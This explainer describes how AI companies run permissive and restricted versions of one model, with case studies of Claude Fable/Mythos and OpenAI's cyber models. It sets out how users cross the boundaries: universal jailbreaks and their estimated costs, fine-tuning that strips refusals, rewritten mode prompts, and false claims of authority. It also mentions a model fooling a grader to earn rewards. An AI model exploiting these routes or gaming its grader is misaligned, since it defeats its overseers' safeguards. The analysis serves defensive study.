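# Permissive and restricted versions of one AI model: how easily can users cross between them?

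## What does it mean to build permissive and restricted versions on one model?

Several AI companies now sell a single trained model in more than one version. The general public gets a restricted version, which refuses, blocks or redirects some requests, mostly on subjects such as cyberattacks and dangerous biology. A smaller group gets a permissive version, which answers more of those requests. These users usually get it through a trusted access program, in which the company verifies a person or organisation before giving them access. The leading current example is Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, which Anthropic launched in June 2026 as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

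Companies have two reasons to build permissive and restricted versions on one model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Making a second version of an existing model is far cheaper than developing a second model. Many requests are also dual-use. A question about a software flaw can come from someone repairing it or from someone planning to exploit it, and refusing everyone leaves the repairer without help.

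The permissive and restricted versions share a trained network, called the backbone, and are separated by a boundary, which is whatever makes them behave differently. A user of the restricted version is therefore often using a network that could already produce the permissive answers, and the practical question is how hard it is for that user to get them.

### Weights, activations and training

A large language model is a neural network, made up of layers of connected nodes that turn an input text into a prediction of what comes next. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed from one user's question to the next. Activations are the numbers the network computes at each layer while it processes a text, so they change with every input. Altering the weights changes the model's behaviour for all later inputs, whereas altering the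 activations changes it only while the alteration is running.

Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous collection of text and other data, which gives it broad knowledge and skills. They then prepare this base model for use in post-training. This includes fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. Developers normally train the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for working malware, during post-training. A version trained to follow instructions but given no refusal training is called a helpful-only model, and companies keep such versions for internal use and testing.

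The product a customer buys includes more than the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates the model, such as GPT-5, from the system around it, such as ChatGPT, which adds an interface, web access and filters. So two products can use identical weights and still respond differently to the same request.

### Withheld behaviour and absent ability

A user cannot tell from a refusal alone whether the model could have answered. The model may be able to produce the answer but post-training steers it away from doing so, in which case the behaviour is withheld. Or the model may never have learned the material, in which case the ability is absent. What it takes to get an answer differs greatly between the two cases.

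Early evidence that refusal training mostly withholds abilities rather than removing them came from small networks. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) fine-tuned networks on artificial tasks and examined their internals. Fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying abilities. It typically added a minimal transformation on top, which they called a "wrapper". A few steps of further training on a task that needed a wrapped ability restored it.

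*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) later examined how safety training changes a model's weights. A layer multiplies its incoming activations x by a matrix of weights W. Safety fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW, so the layer computes Wx + ΔWx. The experiments showed that ΔW affects the activations from unsafe requests more than others. For an ordinary request, ΔWx is small, so the model behaves much as before. Moving a weakly trained model's weights further in the direction of ΔW made it resist jailbreaks better without hurting its performance on safe inputs. One would expect a small, specialised change like this if safety training adds refusal without removing the underlying ability.

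The wrapper picture has limits, because fine-tuning can change a model's abilities. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review of open problems, lists several studies that describe fine-tuning as superficial, but also one in which fine-tuning added new abilities. It also notes that pretrained models resist forgetting, which helps explain why knowledge survives refusal training. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models to refuse questions they lacked the knowledge to answer and requests that were unsafe. When the knowledge-based training came first, the models learned both kinds of refusal and kept their general ability and factual accuracy. The reverse order produced high rates of safety refusal but substantially damaged general ability and factual accuracy. So refusal training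 usually leaves ability intact when developers are careful, but poorly designed training can make the model less competent. A refusal also doesn't prove that the model could have answered well, since a model that declines to plan an attack might have planned it badly.

Developers can keep a model from gaining an ability by controlling what it is trained on. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a project called Deep Ignorance, which filtered proxies for hazardous biological knowledge out of the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models did not acquire the knowledge, so hostile fine-tuning had little to recover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that filtering is ten times as effective as defences that developers add after training. Researchers do not yet know whether filtering stays effective and affordable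 for the largest models.

Filtering also conflicts with selling two versions. If a developer removes data from the shared backbone, the permissive version lacks that knowledge too, unless the developer adds it back in a separate component. The usual arrangement requires the backbone to have the ability and the developer to withhold it from users of the restricted version.

### Five places to put the boundary

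Each of the following gives one backbone two behaviours:

- A mode prompt is text that comes before the user's message, and the same weights refuse or answer depending on which text is there.
- A safety classifier is a separate model, or a small probe on the main model's activations, that screens the restricted version's conversations and blocks or redirects some of them, while the permissive version runs with fewer such checks.
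- A steering vector is a list of numbers that the company adds to the model's activations in one version and omits in the other, shifting behaviour without touching the weights.
- An adapter is a small set of extra weights, often a low-rank (LoRA) update, that the company attaches to the backbone for one version and detaches for the other.
- A separately fine-tuned copy starts from the backbone's weights and gets further training, which leaves the company with two full sets of weights that behave differently.

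A classifier that redirects requests sends them to a fallback model, a weaker model that answers in place of the main one. Claude Fable 5 launched with Claude Opus 4.8 as its fallback model.

Steering is possible because many traits correspond to directions in the space of a network's activations. Barez and colleagues describe "persona vectors" for traits such as sycophancy and malice. A refusal direction is likewise a direction along which requests the model refuses differ from requests it answers.

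Companies also combine these boundaries. In OpenAI's trusted access program for cybersecurity, verified users of the ordinary GPT-5.5 get fewer refusals from classifiers, and a smaller group can use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version with its own training. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes that version as "primarily trained to be more permissive" and says it was not intended to significantly raise cyber capability.

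### What each kind of access lets a user touch

Researchers have long described the release of AI models as a gradient. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces the idea to Solaiman, who ordered releases from fully closed to fully open, and to Shevlane, whose "structured access" keeps the model behind an interface where the developer can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. Four levels of this gradient matter here. The second and third involve an API, an interface through which a customer's software sends requests to the company's servers.

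| Access | What the user controls | Boundaries the user can touch |
|---|---|---|
| Chat application | Their own messages | None directly |
| API with control of the system prompt | Messages and the standing instructions above them | Mode prompt, if it sits in those instructions |
| Fine-tuning API | The above, plus examples for further training | Mode prompt, and refusal stored in an adapter or a fine-tuned copy |
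| Downloaded weights | Everything that runs on their own machine | All five |

A chat user can try to cross a boundary only with a jailbreak, which is an input that makes a model do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of requests. Users with more access can also attempt tampering attacks, which change the model's weights or activations. Customers with a fine-tuning API can change weights within the limits the company sets, and people with downloaded weights can change anything in the model.

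On the second rung, how easily a customer can switch versions depends largely on where the company puts its mode prompt. The system prompt holds standing instructions, which the model gives more weight than a user's message. If the company keeps its mode prompt there, the customer can rewrite it. If the company inserts the mode prompt on its own servers, above anything the customer writes, the customer can only try different inputs.

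Fine-tuning changes the model itself, and a customer can weaken its refusals without meaning to. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) considers a provider that fine-tunes a safety-trained model on a customer's harmless data. In 84 of 138 such runs, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. The provider keeps some control because the resulting model runs on its servers. It can still screen conversations with a classifier and refuse training data that it distrusts.

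The company loses that control once users can download the weights. A user who has them can run the model without the company's classifier, supply any system prompt, and undo earlier safety training. The company cannot recall the copies or make anyone install a fix. It can withhold its own permissive adapter or permissive copy, but that gives little protection if the backbone has the ability, because the user can train a substitute.

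### What "cheaply" means

Anthropic considers it probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak. Its stated aim for Fable 5 was to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale. That is an economic standard, and a simple formula helps in applying it:

Expected cost per successful use = F/N + (c + d·a)/p

F is the cost of developing a method for crossing the boundary, and N is the number of successful uses before the method stops working. Each attempt costs c. With probability d, it also loses the user's account, which costs a to replace, so the average attempt costs c + d·a. Each attempt succeeds with probability p. If attempts are independent, a user needs an average of 1/p attempts per success, so the formula divides the average cost of an attempt by p.

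The numbers in this example are inventions, there only to show how the formula behaves.

| | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| F, developing the method | $10,000 | $200 |
| N, uses it serves | 10 | 1,000 |
| c, one attempt | $1 | $0.01 |
| d, chance of losing the account | 0.05 | 0 |
| a, replacing the account | $100 | not applicable |
| p, chance of success | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Expected cost per successful use | $1,600 | about $0.21 |

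For the hosted model, development costs $1,000 per use. The user then makes 100 attempts on average, paying $100 in fees and losing five accounts worth $500 in total. With downloaded weights, development costs 20 cents per use and the attempts add about a cent. Under these assumptions, crossing the boundary costs more than 7,000 times as much on the hosted model, even if the two backbones are identical.

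Each safeguard changes particular terms. Refusal training and classifiers lower p and raise F. Monitoring raises d. Identity checks raise a, because a banned user cannot simply open another account. Patching lowers N. If the company closes the hole after two uses instead of ten, the hosted cost rises from $1,600 to $5,600. A user who has downloaded the weights has no account to lose and can refuse patches, so the developer can only raise F or lower p in advance. In the extreme case, the model lacks the ability altogether, so p is zero until somebody teaches it, and F has to include the teaching.

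Sharing a method lowers its cost to users. Suppose a $10,000 method is a reliable universal jailbreak, with p at 0.75, and is used 10,000 times in total among the people who share it. The hosted cost falls to $9. A jailbreak can therefore be expensive to discover but cheap to use, and which cost matters to the company depends on how quickly it notices and patches the method.

Measurements exist for some of these terms. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. It multiplies the price of an attempt by the number of candidate methods an attacker tries before one works, and by the number of attempts per candidate. In July 2026 the result was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol,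 so they could give only lower bounds for those models. These figures correspond to F for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's testing tools. An attacker starting without them would pay more, so the estimates are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what an attack would cost.

The formula's simplifications mostly make the attacker's task look easier than it is. It treats each attempt as independent, but a company can add up suspicion over many attempts. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns and bans the user, and reports the worst cases to the authorities. Under such a policy, *d* rises as attempts accumulate, and *a* cannot account for a prison sentence.

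The largest omission is the value of what the user obtains. A cost of $1,600 would deter nearly anyone who wants a phishing email but hardly anyone who expects to steal a million dollars. The relevant value is the uplift, the help the model gives beyond what weaker models and public sources provide. A capable fallback model reduces what an honest user gains by crossing the boundary, and it may do the same for a dishonest one. An answer extracted by a trick can also be worse than the one a permissive version would have given. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that this loss averaged 33.1% of benchmark performance for the weakest Claude model they tested and 7.7% for the strongest.

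Clymer and colleagues account for value by counting time instead of money. Suppose a would-be attacker with a helpful-only model makes Q useful requests a day, so that r requests take r/Q days. Safeguards add E(r), the time spent evading them. In their model, the attacker's chance of causing harm after r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards equals the chance after r/Q days without them. They compare the longer schedule with an estimate of how long such people are willing to persist. On this account, a boundary is strong enough when the added time exceeds the patience of most of the people it is meant to stop, so a boundary that stops a bored amateur may not stop a criminal group with months to spend.

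## Which products do this today, and where is the boundary?

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer permissive and restricted versions of one model, mainly for work in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic runs the same weights for every customer and varies the safety classifiers around them. OpenAI does the same for most verified users, but has also trained separate, more permissive models for a smaller group of security specialists.

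### One network under two names

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that secure critical software, through Project Glasswing. It held back a general release because it lacked strong enough safeguards and, it wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, knew of no other developer that had them. By June the company judged its new classifiers ready. It launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). US export controls interrupted access to both products, but both were available again by 1 July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

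Anthropic has updated the pair twice since then. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, share "identical model weights", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two products. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, are also one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Both 5.2 versions cost $8 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes, but customers have to qualify for the permissive behaviour of Mythos.

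### What happens to a request

With the weights identical, the difference between Fable and Mythos lies in the checks on each conversation. A cybersecurity request to Fable 5.1 goes through these steps, which Anthropic sets out in the system card:

1. A small probe on the model's activations screens all traffic. It escalates anything that looks related to cybersecurity.
2. A separate language model, trained as a classifier, examines the escalated conversation. Its verdict and the probe's together determine whether the system blocks the exchange.
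3. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to the fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Users see a notice whenever the fallback model takes over, a rule Anthropic announced with Fable 5. At launch, more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, and in those sessions Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos.

Running two checks saves computing. The probe can cover everything because it reuses activations that Fable has to produce anyway and so adds little computation, and the larger classifier runs only on what the probe escalates. Anthropic trained the cyber classifiers on examples of harmful exchanges, variants of them that imitate jailbreaks, and attacks from automated red teamers, which are programs that play the attacker. It gave extra weight to long tasks that a model carries out as an agent, because those make widespread abuse possible.

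The fallback model largely determines how much a Fable user loses. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers fired consistently on every cyber evaluation, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly as well as its fallback, Opus 4.8. The underlying network can do far more. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) in 245 of 250 attempts on known Firefox flaws. Claude Opus 5, which is newer than Opus 4.8, did so in 131.

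The classifiers also catch some ordinary programming. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The two models have the same weights, so the safeguards presumably account for the gap.

### Where Anthropic draws the line

Fable 5's classifiers covered three areas at launch: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which here means using Claude's outputs to train a competing model. Fable 5 also had a hidden safeguard against helping to develop frontier AI models. Anthropic replaced it with a visible fallback within 48 hours, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* by the blogger thezvi.

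Anthropic has since narrowed the restrictions in cybersecurity and biology. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, the code programmers write, but still blocks the same search in compiled binaries, the programs computers run. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code of what they protect, while attackers often have only the binary. Fable 5.1 also still blocks writing exploits and penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system with its owner's permission. Anthropic expected these changes to make its cyber safeguards intervene about 60% less per session in Claude Code, its coding tool.

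Fable 5 launched with almost every biology query blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an August update reduced the number of biology queries sent to a fallback model by about 85%. For the update, staff took advice from outside experts and rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed content from blocked content. They then built new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. Fable now answers questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a fallback model, which for biology is now Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that this leaves Fable unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

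Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, because the classifier cannot perfectly separate harmless requests from dangerous ones. Widening this safety margin lets fewer dangerous requests through but interrupts more honest users.

### What verification unlocks

Mythos still has restrictions, including Anthropic's usage policy. It has the same post-training as Fable, including what the model learned about refusing, so it is not a helpful-only model. Approval in one field does not remove the safeguards in others, so a penetration tester using Mythos is subject to the biology classifiers. In practice, "Mythos" refers to several permissive versions of one backbone, with different classifiers relaxed for different people.

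Security workers apply through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which has had three tiers since October 2026. Each tier covers recent Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos.

| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
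| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None set |

The checks get stricter as the permitted work gets riskier. An individual needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number, and attests to certain security measures. For Red Team Access, those measures include company-controlled devices and background checks on staff. A testing firm must also show professional standing, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in collaboration with the US government.

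Even for approved customers, every tier still bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with stated malicious intent. Customers may use the access only for internal work unless they get separate approval for a service they sell, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products in which outside customers could prompt the model. By default, Anthropic keeps data from enrolled customers to help detect misuse. Approved users may still encounter some refusals and mistaken blocks.

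The Life Sciences Verification Program does the equivalent for biology. Approved professionals get Mythos with safeguards suited to research and development, while the safeguards in other fields stay in place. Anthropic says it developed the program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September. At that point only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, although the company was working with the government to admit foreign partners. By November Anthropic had expanded both programs.

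### Results without access to the model

Claude Security gives customers some of the benefit of Mythos without letting them talk to it. The product scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes, and every Claude Enterprise customer can use it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how the user selects a code repository and Mythos scans it in the background. For each flaw it finds, the user receives a category, ratings of confidence and severity, and a proposed fix. A person has to approve any patch. If the user wants interactive help applying one, it comes from whichever models the organisation can already use.

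Anthropic justifies this design by arguing that direct access carries the most risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model toward harm. Someone who can receive only a patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to misuse the model. The company is helping other security vendors build Mythos into their products in the same way. Claude Security itself has since moved to Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

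This arrangement adds a kind of boundary that the five places in the previous section don't fully cover. The customer is using the permissive model, but the surrounding software fixes the task and the form of the answer. The customer controls the code that Mythos reads but has no text box for entering a different request.

### OpenAI's separately trained models

OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and later added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse less security work. By May, OpenAI had three levels of access to GPT-5.5, which it illustrated with two requests about a published software flaw. The default version declined to write a working exploit. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access wrote one for use in an authorised test environment but declined to run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a workflow for attacking the live target and showed that it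 worked on a local test service.

The middle level, like Mythos, relaxes only the classifiers. It lets verified users analyse malware, reverse-engineer compiled programs and check patches. The safeguards still block credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. GPT-5.5-Cyber goes further because OpenAI changed the model as well as the checks around it.

This difference affects what users reach when they get past the restricted version's classifiers. With Fable, they reach the same network that Mythos customers use, with whatever refusals it retains. Someone who gets past the classifiers on GPT-5.5 reaches only the default model, which lacks the training that made GPT-5.5-Cyber more willing, and must still overcome the refusals OpenAI trained into it. GPT-5.5 may be about as capable as GPT-5.5-Cyber, though, because OpenAI did not intend the extra training to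 add much ability.

Separate training also gives the company a second model to serve and test, and results from one version may not hold for the other. OpenAI warned that its first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber might not beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber evaluation. Test results carry over more easily when both versions have identical weights. Anthropic ran its automated alignment assessment on Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5 would behave similarly. That inference covers only the network, so the company still has to test Fable's classifiers separately.

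OpenAI's admission rules broadly resemble Anthropic's. Individuals and organisations can apply, and OpenAI considers identity checks, risk, intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Customers cannot resell their access or use it in products for outsiders, and buying a contract does not guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. Since June, individuals who use the most permissive models have had to turn on stronger account security. Organisations can instead attest that their staff log in by a method that resists phishing.

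These rules date from the GPT-5.5 generation. OpenAI has since continued its line of specialised models. Anthropic's comparisons for Mythos 5.2 include a score for one called GPT-6 Cyber.

For biology, OpenAI offers selected institutions what it calls a "less restricted version of our services" through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. Applicants need an existing service agreement, and the company considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access. It is unclear from the description whether those institutions get different weights or only fewer checks.

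### Why companies do it, and who objects

The companies mainly argue that the public version blocks work that society needs. A security team may have to write an exploit to test a repair. Biologists face the same difficulty, and Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash. A classifier that sees only the request for the toxic component has little evidence of whether it came from a drug company or a poisoner. Verification adds information about the person that the text of the request cannot reliably supply.

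Offering two versions also lets a company release a model sooner. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. It launched with a very broad one instead, so programmers and office workers got the new model immediately, while biologists mostly got the fallback. Defenders had been using Mythos Preview since April, which gave them time to repair software before attackers got models of similar ability. Anthropic needed only one expensive underlying model to do all of this.

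Fable 5's launch drew a backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions, pharmaphorum reported in *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security researcher Helton wrote that he was surprised when Claude Code stopped his work and pointed him to an application form. The Cyber Verification Program approved him a few days later, a modest delay for one established professional, though he still had to ask a supplier for permission to do his job.

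A larger objection concerns who decides on access. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw it "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days. OpenAI also has plenty of discretion in assessing who would strengthen cybersecurity. The US government has a role in Anthropic's biology program and its highest cyber tier, which is awkward for a foreign hospital or power company with equally good reasons to want access.

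The rules also favour established organisations. An independent penetration tester can get Defense Access from Anthropic, but not the tier that covers penetration testing. A small firm without an accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. These requirements make it harder for criminals to pose as testers, but they also exclude some competent people who have done nothing wrong.

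The table lists the arrangements by product. The OpenAI cyber entries describe the rules for GPT-5.5.

| Product | Boundary | Who gets the permissive version | Identity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable and Mythos, cybersecurity | Safety classifiers around identical weights | Security professionals and organisations in the Cyber Verification Program | Photo ID for individuals; business registration for organisations; further evidence for higher tiers |
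| Claude Fable and Mythos, biology | Safety classifiers around identical weights | Professionals in the Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetting through a program developed with the US government |
| Claude Security | Software that fixes the task and returns only findings | Claude Enterprise customers, who receive results but cannot prompt Mythos | An Enterprise account |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Fewer classifier blocks on the ordinary model | Approved individuals and organisations doing defensive work | Identity and trust verification |
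| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Separate training, plus account controls | A smaller group doing authorised offensive testing | Stronger verification and separate approval |
| OpenAI's life science program | A less restricted version of its services | Selected institutions with service agreements | Review of the institution, including its biosafety and security controls |

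## If a prompt or password selects the permissive mode, can any user select it?

The products in the previous section use classifiers or separate training to keep their versions apart. A mode prompt is simpler to use, because moving a customer from one version to the other takes only a change of wording. The risk is that users will make the same change themselves, if they control the prompt or can write something the model treats as equally authoritative.

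### Why the model cannot check who is speaking

An application may keep the company's instructions and the user's message in separate fields, but the model receives both in one sequence of tokens, with special markers showing where each part begins. The network processes all the tokens in the same way, and it learns only through training to prioritize text after one marker over text after another.

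An operating system records what each program may do and enforces those limits whatever the program requests. Wallace and colleagues compared this with language models in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), writing that applications built on the models executed every instruction as if in "kernel mode", the state in which software has full control of a computer. They proposed training models to defer to the more privileged source when two instructions conflict. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which extends the idea to five levels of privilege, they used three levels and trained GPT-3.5 to follow them.

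OpenAI's current ranking has four levels. The system message comes from the company, the developer message from a customer building an application, the user message from the person using it, and the tool message from a search engine or other software. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the ranking as a procedure:

1. Start with B₀, the set of all possible responses.
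2. Take the sources in order of priority. Let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy source i.
3. If some response in Bᵢ₋₁ is also in Cᵢ, keep only the responses in both sets. Otherwise ignore source i and leave the set as it was.

Suppose a mode prompt forbids writing exploits. The model will still answer in French if a user asks, because a response can satisfy both instructions. If the user asks for an exploit, no response can satisfy both, and the model follows the mode prompt.

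The procedure settles conflicts between instructions, but it doesn't help with false statements. If the mode prompt instead permits exploits for security professionals, any user can claim to be one. That claim doesn't conflict with the prompt, so a model could follow the ranking and still give the permissive answer to someone who isn't one. Anthropic measured this weakness in about 4,100 simulated sessions in which another model probed Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authority more readily than Opus 5 did, and about as readily as Mythos 5.

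### How well current models follow the ranking

Training can make models follow the ranking much more reliably. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks such as keeping a PIN secret. A second model wrote messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, tested them on it and revised them. A short program graded each answer, which made it harder for GPT-5-Mini to earn rewards by fooling the grader.

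After the training, average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. When the system prompt contained a safety policy, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Robustness against human testers who adapted their attempts to the model's answers rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The training also made the model slightly worse in ordinary use, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

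The result with human testers matters most for a mode prompt, because users who want the permissive version will adapt as the testers did. The trained model still failed about 12% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, a user would need eight or nine attempts on average to succeed, so the prompt would be only a small obstacle unless the company also watched for repeated attempts.

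The gains also depended on whose instructions conflicted. The model's score rose from 83% to 95% on conflicts between the developer and the user, but stayed at 86% on conflicts between the system message and the developer. A company that puts its mode prompt in the system message and sells API access relies on the model to handle the second kind of conflict correctly, because its customers write the developer message.

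Other companies' models vary widely in how reliably they follow the system prompt when a user asks for something it forbids. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between a system prompt and a user, running each conflict five times per configuration. The system prompt might forbid a word, a topic or the use of a tool, and the user would ask for it directly or indirectly. The models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average, with closed-weight models at 88.7% and models with downloadable weights at 78.6%. GPT 5.4 reached 98.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 93.1% and Qwen 3 235B 60.4%.

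Compliance also depended on the kind of rule. Models obeyed limits on topic and stance 93.8% of the time, which is encouraging for a prompt that puts a subject off limits, but they obeyed a ban on all tool calls only 53.2% of the time. A company that wants its restricted version to use no tools would do better not to connect any.

Careful wording also improved compliance. On 99 scenarios that McCauley and colleagues ran at several levels of strictness, compliance was 78.3% with a plainly stated rule and 93.2% with added clauses that anticipated attempts to override it. Compliance fell to 85.0% when the prompt also prescribed the exact refusal, but a model could lose marks there for refusing in the wrong words. All of these conflicts lasted a single user turn, so the scores better reflect how a model treats a casual request than how it withstands a determined user.

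Some models barely follow the ranking. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) sorted eight models into those that favoured the system prompt, those that favoured the user and those for which the position of an instruction made no difference. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, although its activations contained a signal that predicted which side it would follow. The tests used formatting and style rules, so it is unknown whether the same internal process settles conflicts over safety.

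### What a system prompt adds

Anthropic tested the same Fable 5.1 weights with and without its own system prompt, a comparison that companies rarely publish. It sent the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, each as a single message, and counted a response as harmless if it did not facilitate the harm requested. It ran this test through the API with no system prompt, then with a nearly final version of its prompt for claude.ai, its consumer service. It also tested harmless requests on sensitive subjects and longer conversations in which a simulated user pushed toward a harmful outcome.

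| Test of Fable 5.1 | API, no system prompt | claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: harmless responses | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Benign requests: refusals | 0% | 0.34% |
| Child safety conversations: appropriate throughout | 84% | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm conversations: appropriate throughout | 60% | 94% |

The prompt reduced the rate of harmful responses to single requests from 5.33% to 0.47%, but caused a few refusals of benign requests. The improvement was larger in long conversations, where the model without a prompt sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Anthropic could also change the prompt quickly. Shortly before launch, it added language to stop the model from describing self-harm as effective, which partly fixed the problem without retraining.

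Even without the prompt, the model gave a harmless response to nearly 95% of the harmful requests. Most of the restriction therefore comes from the weights, and a user who removed the prompt would not have a helpful-only model. The grading was also deliberately strict. Many of the responses graded as failures discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail.

The test does not measure how hard the prompt is to override, because the single requests were plain and Anthropic removed the prompt rather than trying to override it. It also does not compare Fable with Mythos, because Anthropic switched off the production classifiers that separate them. A system prompt that asks for permissive behaviour could produce a larger gap than an API call with no system prompt.

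API requests don't include the claude.ai prompt, so anyone with API access can already choose the less restricted version of the behaviour it controls. Anthropic accepts this and encourages developers to write similar safeguards into their own system prompts.

### Modes trained into the weights

A company can train the model to switch modes when its input contains particular text, which should make the modes more distinct than an ordinary prompt would. Researchers tried several versions of this in 2024, on models that are small and old by today's standards.

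In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) trained models to follow a "safety config", a description in the system prompt of what to allow and forbid. A game studio's config might permit violent scenes but forbid severed limbs. The researchers combined eight categories of risk and ten templates into 2,560 configs, and used them to build 122,000 training examples, each pairing a preferred response with a rejected one. To choose between responses, they gave the largest penalty to forbidden content, a smaller one to failure to address the request, and the smallest to risky content that the config permitted.

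They then gave each response a score of h × f, where h is its helpfulness from 0 to 1 and f is +1 if the config allows the content and −1 if it does not. A refusal scores zero. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.408 after training, compared with 0.217 when it had only the config and five worked examples in its prompt. After training, 52.0% of its responses were helpful and allowed, while 5.2% were helpful but forbidden. The share of helpful but forbidden responses was 8.0% with kinds of config that it had not seen in training.

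These errors came from requests that the config forbade, without anyone attacking the config. The design depends on keeping users from rewriting the config. Authorised customers propose a config, the provider reviews it, and end users get an interface with the approved config already in place. Zhang and colleagues say that end users should never have direct access to the controllable model.

In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the readable description with a secret key of ten random tokens. They trained three Llama models on pairs of answers and refusals, with the answer preferred when a medical question came with the key and the refusal preferred when it didn't. A second experiment locked facts about fictional authors instead of medical knowledge.

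The lock worked well on ordinary questions. The Llama 3 version correctly answered or refused 99.8% of the time in the medical experiment, and the figure was 94.75% for the invented authors. The researchers also tried ten wrong keys at each of three lengths (5, 10 and 20 tokens), and every model refused every locked question.

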